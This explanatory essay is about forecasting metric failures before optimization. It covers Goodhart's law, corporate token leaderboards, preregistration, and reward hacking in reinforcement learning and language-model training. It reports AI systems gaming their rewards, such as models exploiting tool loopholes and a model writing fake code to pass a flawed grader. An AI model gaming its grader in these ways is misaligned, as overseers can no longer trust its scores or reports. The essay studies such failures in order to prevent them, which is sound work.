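# Predicting how a metric will fail before optimizing it

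## What it means to predict a metric's failures in advance

A metric is a number that a team or an automated training process tries to raise. It stands in for an intended goal, which is what the designers want, but measures that goal only partly. For example, a school that wants its students to learn counts exam marks, and a shop that wants loyal customers counts sales. Because the metric and the goal differ, the metric can rise while progress toward the goal stalls or reverses. Each specific way this can happen is a failure mode. Teams mostly discover failure modes after the fact, though some teams could have predicted them. Writing a prediction down lets other people check it.

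In 2026, for example, large technology companies wanted their staff to get more done with AI, and token counts were easy to collect. Tokens are the fragments of text, about the size of a short word, that language models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. According to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026), a Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used, which totaled more than 60 trillion over 30 days. Amazon also had a ranking, linked to its developer platform Kiro. Some employees climbed it by giving unnecessary work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Cloud costs rose, and Amazon took the dashboard down.

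Amazon had never officially made the token count a target. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that, according to a spokesperson, employees had created the ranking as a beta project without formal approval. The company had also told staff that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. So a number can become a target even if nobody attaches a reward to it. The metric also made some sense. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the best engineer on staff spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Heavy use and good work may well have gone together until people began trying to raise the count.

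Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, reports that Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, proposed ranking engineers by output instead. But output also has to be measured. Lopopolo (2026), in *A 50-year-old economics law explains why AI tokenmaxxing was always going to …*, cites a working paper that followed more than 100,000 software developers and found that coding agents raised the lines of code they wrote by 741% but their software releases by only 20%. A company that measured output by lines of code would have replaced one failure mode with another.

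### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart described it in monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled one mechanism in 1991, which Lopopolo also describes. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, incentives pull effort toward those tasks.

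Goodhart's law gives little detail as a forecast. From the law alone, a manager at Amazon could have concluded that token counts would soon mean less, but not that staff would run agents on pointless tasks, how many would do it, or how soon. More detailed versions exist, including David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four variants, but general awareness of the problem does not seem to change much on its own. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports from a 2026 survey that 58% of respondents work in organizations that measure AI's impact by token use, while 57% call that measure ineffective.

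Software under training can exploit a metric much as staff do. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so as to collect more. In the notation of Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

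where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps that count, and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards weigh against immediate ones. The reward is the metric here. The intended goal appears nowhere in the sum, except so far as the designers managed to put it into $r_t$.

Developers now rely heavily on this method to adapt language models after their initial training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) explains that the reward can come from human feedback, from checks that a program can run, or from another model that judges quality. The grader is whatever turns an attempt at a task into a reward. The training environment consists of the task, the tools and the grader. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

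Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Catalogs of such cases also call it specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying a classmate's homework answers. In one case it describes, researchers wanted a simulated robot to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues also note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses. So a prediction based on what today's system does can go out of date when the system improves.

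Flipping that block is one instance of a broader class of failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates four kinds of reward hacking: exploiting errors in a learned reward, exploiting the particular tests a grader runs, manipulating the software the task runs in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The paper warns against pooling them into a single rate. Predictions should not be pooled either, because it is easier to foresee that a model will exploit its tests than to foresee which test it will exploit and how.

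### What a usable failure list records

A failure list is a dated list of the ways a team expects a metric to fail, which the team finalizes before optimization starts. The idea comes from pre-registration, in which researchers record and date their predictions and their plan for testing them before they know the results. To be useful later, each entry needs more than a description of the failure. The table shows one invented entry for a token leaderboard.

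| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior expected | Staff run AI agents on tasks nobody needs, in order to climb the ranking |
| Sign that would reveal it | In a random sample of 100 agent sessions a month, sessions whose output nobody used within a week |
| Threshold | More than 20 of the 100 |
| Probability | 80% |
| Deadline | 90 days after launch |
| Owner | One named engineer on the tools team |
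| Planned response | Remove the ranking; keep the counts for cost control |

A prediction's usefulness depends mostly on the sign and the threshold it names. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The prediction "The model will exploit its tools" is true of both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Adding "in more than 5% of attempts on this benchmark" makes the prediction informative, because it could then turn out false, as it would have for DeepSeek-V3. Such rates depend on the benchmark's protocol, so a team has to settle beforehand what counts as an exploit and who decides doubtful cases. It also needs to know the rate before launch. Some share of office work is always useless, for example, and a threshold below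 that share would be crossed on the first day.

For training runs, a single number can combine threshold and timing. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are reward hacks. A forecaster can predict that step, then check the training logs to see how close the prediction was.

A second measure can also serve as a sign of failure. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a company that pays people for sales, which makes them overzealous in selling. The damage would show up as fewer repeat purchases or less satisfied customers. If the company decides in advance how far repeat purchases may fall before it acts, repeat purchases become a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse by more than a set limit.

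The owner and the planned response make the list more than a forecast. The owner has to check for the sign on the set date, and a team that has already agreed what to do has less room to argue the result away. However, a list of ways to game a leaderboard also shows people how to game it. Manheim suggests keeping a metric secret when designers find weaknesses they cannot remove. The team can protect the list in a similar way by giving a sealed, dated copy to someone outside the project and opening it at the deadline.

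### Why memory will not do

People who know an outcome tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was and to misremember what they expected, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth documented it in 1975, using students' forecasts about President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their forecasts, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened.

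It is natural to call a failure inevitable after it has happened. Lopopolo wrote in a headline that the race to use tokens "was always going to fail" after Meta had taken its leaderboard down. The claim may be correct, and economists had warned about such metrics for decades. But the headline cannot count as a successful prediction, because nobody knows what Lopopolo would have written in January, or how confidently.

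Unrecorded predictions are unreliable partly because memory is faulty, but also because no one can calculate how often the predictor was right. Someone who expects every new metric to fail will be right about each one that does, and the wrong predictions go unnoticed because few articles are written about leaderboards that worked. People can also reinterpret a remembered prediction, deciding afterwards that "people will misuse this" meant exactly the misuse that occurred. An unrecorded prediction is therefore worthless as evidence of foresight, even when the person reporting it is honest and happens to be right.

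### Scoring a list

Suppose a company lists ten ways its leaderboard could fail, then launches it. By the deadline, four of the ten have occurred. These four are hits, and the other six are false alarms. Reviewers find eight failures in the logs altogether. Four are the hits, and the other four, which no entry describes exactly, are misses.

Precision is the share of listed failures that occurred, 4/10 or 40%. Recall is the share of actual failures that the team had listed, 4/8 or 50%.

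Recall depends on how closely the scorer requires a prediction to match the failure. Suppose two of the four misses belong to a failure class on the team's list. For example, the team predicted that staff would have agents write reports nobody reads, but staff had agents summarize the same handbook hundreds of times. Both use tokens to produce useless output. If the scorer gives credit for the class, recall rises to 6/8, or 75%. Predicting the exact failure lets a team build an alarm for it or close the loophole, while predicting only the class tells the team roughly where to look. The team needs to define its classes before launch, because a class as wide as "misuse of AI tools" would include all eight failures and raise recall to 100%.

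Precision and recall also trade off against each other. A list of a hundred entries that covered all eight failures would have perfect recall but 8% precision, and hardly anyone could watch for a hundred things. The eight are only the failures that reviewers found, so a careless search may inflate recall. If four more went undetected, recall by instance was really 4/12, or 33%.

Probabilities allow a finer test. The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is

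$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. The entry in the table gave 80%. If more than 20 of the 100 sampled sessions turn out useless in time, it scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$; if not, $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless. Averaged over a list, the score penalizes blanket pessimism: a team that gives 90% to all ten entries, of which four occur, averages 0.49, much worse than the person who always answers 50%. Misses leave the Brier score untouched, however, because nobody assigned them a probability. It cannot replace recall.

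Preventing a predicted failure can make the prediction look wrong. If the team foresees pointless agent runs and caps each person's daily tokens before launch, the behavior may never appear, and the entry looks like a false alarm although it was perhaps the most useful one on the list. If the team blocked three of the six false alarms this way, excluding them gives a precision of 4/7, or 57%. But this exclusion is easy to abuse, since a team could claim that it prevented any failure it wrongly predicted. A dated record of the fix helps. So does stating the probability conditionally ("80% if we set no cap"), provided somebody then tests the condition, for instance by leaving the cap off in one department for a month. The equivalent test in reinforcement learning is a short run with the loophole left open. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether a behavior persists once the loophole is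 closed. The same comparison can test a prediction, which was right if the exploit appears with the loophole open and disappears once it is closed.

Vague predictions inflate scores. "Staff will game the leaderboard" can hardly turn out wrong, because in a company of thousands somebody will do something that fits. Goodhart's law would have the same defect if it were copied onto a failure list. A simple check before launch is to ask whoever wrote each entry what result would prove it wrong. If they cannot name one, the entry should not count as a hit.

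### The nearest existing proposals

Manheim's article on metric design comes close to recommending such a list. It recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could game a proposed metric and then improve the metric or add conditions to the reward. The advice dates back at least to an earlier draft, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). The 2023 version makes it part of a six-step process. Designers study the system and the people it affects, identify the goals, and choose which properties the metric needs, such as low cost, fairness or resistance to corruption. They then brainstorm possible measures and note what those leave out. In the fifth step, they look for likely failure modes, partly through premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. In the last step, they set a date or interval for reviewing the metric and triggers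 for an earlier review.

A team that followed these steps would have written down the expected behaviors, some responses and a review date. It would not have a probability or a threshold for each failure, so nobody could score its predictions afterwards. Manheim's aim is to improve metrics, not to score predictions. Manheim also warns that responses to predicted gaming can cause harm. If a school measures teachers' hours in the classroom, lesson planning suffers. If it then requires planning and every other useful activity by rule, teachers lose the freedom to choose what their pupils need. The article names no organization that had used the full process, and it is unclear how widely the process has been used since.

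Gilbert and colleagues approached the problem from reinforcement learning with the Reward Report, a six-part document that covers a system's basic details, what it optimizes and why, the people and institutions it affects, its technical implementation, its evaluation, and its maintenance. Designers list the performance metrics in the reward, along with "oversight metrics" that are worth monitoring but not part of the reward. They also state when they will revisit the report, which events would require an earlier revision, and what has changed since the last version.

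Under the heading "Known failure modes", designers describe earlier instances of reward hacking or misalignment in the same field and explain how the current system avoids them. The section therefore records past failures, which can inform predictions, rather than predicting how the current system will fail. This emphasis follows from the view behind the reports that designers cannot specify everything beforehand and that important properties may emerge only in use. The reports are "living documents", open to revision. The view is reasonable, but revising a report makes its original predictions harder to score, because a reader could recover what the designers first expected only from the log of changes.

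Their worked example, on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, shows the gap. Meta released the chatbot in August 2022, and the report is dated September, after the launch. The performance metrics include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users give to each message. Under "Known failure modes" the report lists filters for offensive language, tests for bias, and an acknowledgement that the bot will sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical statements. The last is a prediction of sorts, but it gives no rate, so it could not have been wrong. Nothing under the heading describes how the votes could improve while the conversations got worse. A better candidate for a predicted failure appears elsewhere in the report, where they ask how Meta will update its detection of trolls as hostile users learn to evade it, but they leave the question unanswered.

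Reward Reports have found little visible use. Nathan Lambert, his co-authors on the paper and their collaborators wrote examples for BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. Lambert also explains the format in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a unit he wrote for a Hugging Face online course. The project's website, Reward Reports, offers a template but lists no adopters, and no company is publicly known to complete the reports routinely for its own systems.

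As of December 2026, registering a list of expected failures before optimizing a metric does not seem to be an established practice. Some researchers make forecasts before a training run, as in *SimHack*, but they forecast when reward hacking will become dominant, not what forms it will take. Evidence about how well people foresee metric failures therefore has to come from records that teams made for other purposes, such as registered hypotheses, hazard lists and internal warnings. Many of these records lack a probability or a deadline.

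## Failures that can be derived from a metric's definition

Anyone who knows what a metric counts and leaves out can predict some of its failures without data, by working out how the metric could rise without progress toward the goal. Some of these derivations take one line of arithmetic. Others are theorems, and a designer has to check that their assumptions hold before relying on them.

### Four mechanisms

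*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures by what breaks the link between metric and goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an inexact metric also selects for its errors. A university that admits the ten best scorers on an exam gets some applicants who guessed well. In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes that selection reaches. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds above their design limits, so the highest readings are a poor guide to damage.

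In causal Goodhart, the designer's action changes the relationship that made the metric useful. A planner who sites windmills by measured wind speed may build so many in one area that they slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own aims respond to the metric. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

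Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact metric, so a designer can safely predict it. Predicting extremal, causal or adversarial Goodhart requires facts that the definition doesn't contain: respectively, where the usual range ends, what causes what, and who stands to gain.

### How much of a high score is real

A designer can also calculate the size of the regressional effect. Suppose an option's score $M$ is its true value $V$ plus an independent error $E$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true value of an option that scores $m$ is

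$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,m$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of the true value and the error. If they are equal, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Nothing distinguishes the two parts of the score, so on average each supplies half of it. If the error has only a quarter of the variance of the true value, the expected true value is 3.2.

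Choosing the highest scorer is still the right decision here, though a team that expects 4 will be disappointed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the options above it keeps growing, even though the correlation between their scores and their true values shrinks toward zero. They also drop the assumption that true value and error are independent. If the true value has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$, and their covariance is $c$, the true value's share of a very high score is about $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. For $a=4$ and $b=1$, this share is 80% when $c=0$, 71% when $c=1$ and 100% when $c=-1$.

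Heavy-tailed errors change the conclusion. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal one. A scoring bug that adds 100 points to one option in every thousand is a crude approximation. Suppose there are 10,000 options, their true values have a standard normal distribution, and the bug is the only error. Selecting options that score above 3 yields about 13 unaffected options and 10 buggy ones, with an average true value of about 1.9. Selecting those that score above 50 yields only the buggy ones, whose true values average 0, the same as options drawn at random.

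*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the selection threshold far enough brings the expected true value back to the average of all options. If the errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a strong case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, so that extreme selection drives the true value to its minimum.

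A metric's definition does not show how heavy the tail of its errors is. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, which grade text for training language models, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. But they thought the errors were probably not independent of quality, as their reassuring theorem about light tails requires them to be.

### What the metric leaves out

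In their 1991 model, Holmström and Milgrom assume that a risk-averse worker divides effort among several tasks, and that more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. They also assume that the employer sees only noisy signals, which are worse for some tasks than for others. Under these assumptions, a strong bonus for the well-measured task can do more harm than a fixed wage. The argument weakens if work on one task makes the others easier.

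Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that training responds to the evaluation, and that effort is limited. It follows that a trained system puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. They also propose an index that a designer could compute before deployment:

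$$D_i = \lambda \frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the designer values dimension $i$, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward (zero if nobody measures it), and $\lambda$ is how much the reward, rather than the designer's goal, drives behavior. Suppose a designer values pleasing answers, accuracy and brevity equally ($w_i=1$ for each), but the reward gives them weights of 5, 1.2 and 0. With $\lambda=0.5$, the indices are 3, 1.1 and 0.5. If effort is equally productive in all three, the system puts the most effort into pleasing answers and the least into brevity.

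The ranking is sound, but Wang and Huang also claim that any measured dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort, which does not follow when total effort is fixed. In this example, if quality grows with the square root of effort, accuracy gets about 12% of the effort instead of its ideal third, because pleasing the user takes 86%. Computing the index also requires an estimate of $\lambda$, which comes from comparing behavior with and without evaluation. The paper's examples, flattery and padded answers, were already familiar failures, so they do not test whether the index can predict failures before they are observed.

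A second result in the paper applies to agents with many tools, where any pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. If a fixed share of pairs interact and the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the evaluation covers a smaller fraction of the interactions as tools are added.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how far unmeasured attributes will fall. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system starts there and optimizes only revenue and engagement, those two can rise to about 7.1 each, but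 only if diversity and well-being fall to zero. The metric, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, then rises from 10 to 14.1, while overall value falls from 20 to 14.1.

The general theorem assumes that people value every attribute, that a resource limit forces trade-offs, and that the optimizer increases a fixed, incomplete metric as far as possible. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Losses can grow without limit only if gains in any one attribute eventually stop being worth the resulting losses in others, and an omitted attribute can fall very far. The damage is bounded in the recommender example because attributes cannot fall below zero. Early optimization may even help, and the theorem does not show when a team should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the omitted attributes constant, or updating the metric often enough,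 can avoid the loss.

### Points an agent can collect again

Some metrics fail because an agent can score repeatedly for the same thing. Suppose a racing game has three targets worth one point each, which reappear every 10 steps. Finishing is worth 20 points, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that can circle past all three targets in 10 steps collects them about 100 times, for about 300 points. An agent that heads straight for the finish scores 20 points plus any targets it hits on the way. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent similarly circled through reappearing targets instead of finishing the race.

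A bigger reward for finishing might not stop the circling, because a capable agent could circle for most of the episode and finish at the last moment, collecting both rewards. Circling earns 0.3 points per step, so a penalty of more than 0.3 points per step would remove the incentive. So would rewarding each target only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports a failure of the same kind, in which a language model wrote a reward function for a grid puzzle that gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

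Designers add such points because an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the finish. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add them without changing which behavior is best. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, such as its closeness to the finish. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

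$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In the undiscounted case, $\gamma=1$, and the extra reward over a path of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. On a closed loop $s_T=s_0$, so the total is zero. An agent that moves through states with potentials 2, 5 and 9 and back to the first earns 3, then 4, then loses 7.

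With discounting, the added points total $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This is the same for every policy from a given start, so the ranking of policies does not change. The reappearing targets break this rule because the agent gains three points each time it completes a circuit and returns to the same state. A designer can look for such loops before training. The guarantee applies only to the added points, so any flaw in the original reward remains.

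### Checks on published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied pen-and-paper checks to rewards that researchers had used. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined 10 in detail, often by writing to the researchers. One of the eight checks they devised was whether the reward ranks two outcomes the way people would. They were able to compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score.

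One of the seven came with the driving simulator CARLA. It gives the car a point for each meter of progress along the route and takes the point back if the car retreats, so driving in circles gains nothing, as with a potential. But the car keeps its points when it crashes. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Its total is 501, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

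For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how risky driving had to be before parking scored higher. One reward, for crossing an intersection, gave about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for a safe crossing. If $p$ is the chance of crossing safely, the car should be indifferent when

$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.83$. Driving therefore scores higher than waiting even if the car crashes on 16 of every 100 crossings. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest still favored driving at about 2,000 times that teenager's crash rate.

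These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. They also describe how the rewards rank outcomes, not how trained cars behaved. Under CARLA's reward, a safe trip earns 1,003, so an agent has a strong incentive to complete the route safely if it can, and the flaw matters when it can't. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published results, perhaps because the researchers who designed the rewards had adjusted them until such behavior disappeared.

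That kind of adjustment was common. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error, training an agent, watching it, changing the reward and training again. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded helpful-looking behavior, such as staying near the center of the lane, as well as real outcomes. They examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight discussed whether the additions left the best policy unchanged.

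Serena Booth, Knox and others tested this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In computer experiments, they found that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that the reward works less well with another. They also found overfitting when they watched experienced practitioners design rewards. The practitioners tended to judge how good each action was in each state, while the algorithm maximizes total reward. This makes it easy to miss loops that an agent can repeat to collect reward, because each step can look reasonable by itself. Trial and error removes the exploits that the current agent finds, but checking the reward's definition on paper can also catch some that only a better agent would find.

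### When a reward cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of when a metric can be exploited. A metric is hackable with respect to a goal if there are two policies where one scores higher on the metric and the other scores higher on the goal.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen equally. If the metric counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Leaving out the kitchen can then hide an improvement but cannot reverse the owner's ranking.

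This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on the metric and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 but is worth 1, so the metric favors the policy that is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies including random ones, a metric is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the metric or the goal gives every policy the same value. The same is true when considering only policies that score well on the metric.

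According to an earlier theorem, a useful, unhackable metric that differs from the goal always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. The original required only that the set contain at least two policies that behave differently. But if the set contains only two policies, any metric that distinguishes them ranks them either as the goal does or in the opposite order. The corrected theorem excludes two-policy sets.

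A designer who applied the definition strictly would list almost every metric as a potential failure, which would make the list useless. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable metric may never be hacked, because training may not reach the bad policies. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the metric does worse on the goal than a chosen baseline policy, such as typical human driving. Under this definition, a designer can find that a metric was not hacked, but only after someone measures how well the baseline policy does on the goal.

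### Graders that make mistakes

In much of today's language model training, the metric is a grader that accepts or rejects each answer. If the grader's mistakes are random, their effect depends on the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that accuracy improves when this difference is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a difference of 0.7, so a model should still learn from it, but more slowly than from a grader that makes no mistakes.

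The effects of grading mistakes are harder to forecast when the mistakes follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately flawed graders. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python" left one model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader. The model had learned to write imitation code with a made-up output. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly" instead, accuracy stalled at 64.3%, since a model can open a correct solution with that word. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

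*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and likewise concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. It also notes that nearly all published error rates come from tests on a fixed set of answers, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones. One grader in the review rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

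Accuracy can also fall while the reward rises. Suppose a grader accepts 50% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are both accepted and correct. Later it accepts 60%, but 30% of those are wrong, which leaves 42%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derived the general condition for this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* and proved that the training record alone cannot reveal it. They compared a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where the same grader accepts some wrong answers. The model receives identical rewards in both, so the training records look the same. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means.

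### From a failure class to an instance

A designer could have predicted two kinds of failure from the definition of the metric behind the token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon. The metric left out whether anyone used the output, so effort could be expected to move from useful work to token use. It also rewarded repetition, because running the same job twice counted twice. But predicting that staff would give agents pointless tasks would also have required knowing that the agents could run with little supervision, that the employer paid the bill, and that staff thought managers were watching.

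The racing game has the same limitation. The list of points shows that an agent can earn more points by repeating a circuit, but not how long a circuit takes, so the designer has to measure the track. If the shortest circuit took 143 steps instead of 10, an agent could complete only six in an episode and collect 18 points, less than the prize for finishing.

A metric's definition therefore reliably reveals classes of failure, but identifying a specific failure also requires facts about the environment and about what the agent or the staff can do. Even with those facts, a derivation gives only the expected behavior and perhaps a sign to watch for. Estimating the failure's probability requires other evidence, such as a trial run or the record of similar metrics.

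## Registered predictions in medicine, psychology and machine learning

Researchers in medicine and psychology have registered many thousands of predictions, and others have followed up on some of them. Most of these predictions are that a treatment will work or an effect will appear, not that a metric will fail. But the people who made them usually hoped for a particular result, as a team that has built a metric does, so their record shows how well a written prediction holds up when its authors have a stake in the outcome.

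### How registration works

Medical researchers set up the first registries of clinical trials in the 1960s to help recruit participants. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces pre-registration in today's sense to parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of a new parapsychology journal, began asking experimenters to state their hypotheses and outline their experiments before starting. Medicine later adopted the practice on a much larger scale. A 1997 US law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and in the following decade many major journals began to publish only trials that had been registered in advance.

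Suppose a team wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks. It writes down its hypothesis and a primary outcome, the one result by which it will judge the drug, such as heart attacks within five years. It also lists secondary outcomes, such as blood pressure, and decides how many patients to recruit, whom to exclude and which statistical test to use. It then files the plan with a registry, which time-stamps it and keeps the earlier versions if the team changes it. After the trial, the team reports every outcome in the plan. Trials rarely go exactly as expected, so the team may depart from the plan, but it has to disclose and explain each deviation.

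The primary outcome matters because most trials measure many things. Suppose the drug does nothing, the team measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that at least one test shows a benefit is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40$$

A team testing a useless drug could therefore claim success 40% of the time if it picked its main outcome after seeing the results, compared with 5% if it picked beforehand.

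Under ordinary registration, a journal can still reject a study because the result is dull. A registered report prevents this. The researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, while reviewers can still ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers then check the finished paper against the plan.

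### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, but none of the earlier teams had.

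The success rate may have fallen because the later teams had to choose their primary outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later papers, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, they could have reported a success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had no identified primary outcome.

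Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for why later trials failed more often. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so comparing new treatments with effective older ones probably wasn't the cause. Companies helped pay for or supplied drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would if anything favor positive results. A shortage of promising new drugs is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.

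The later trials also relied less on indirect measures, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. By a count from the paper's trial lists, 16 of the 30 early trials used one, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Indirect measures are often easier to improve than survival, but the success rate also fell among the trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

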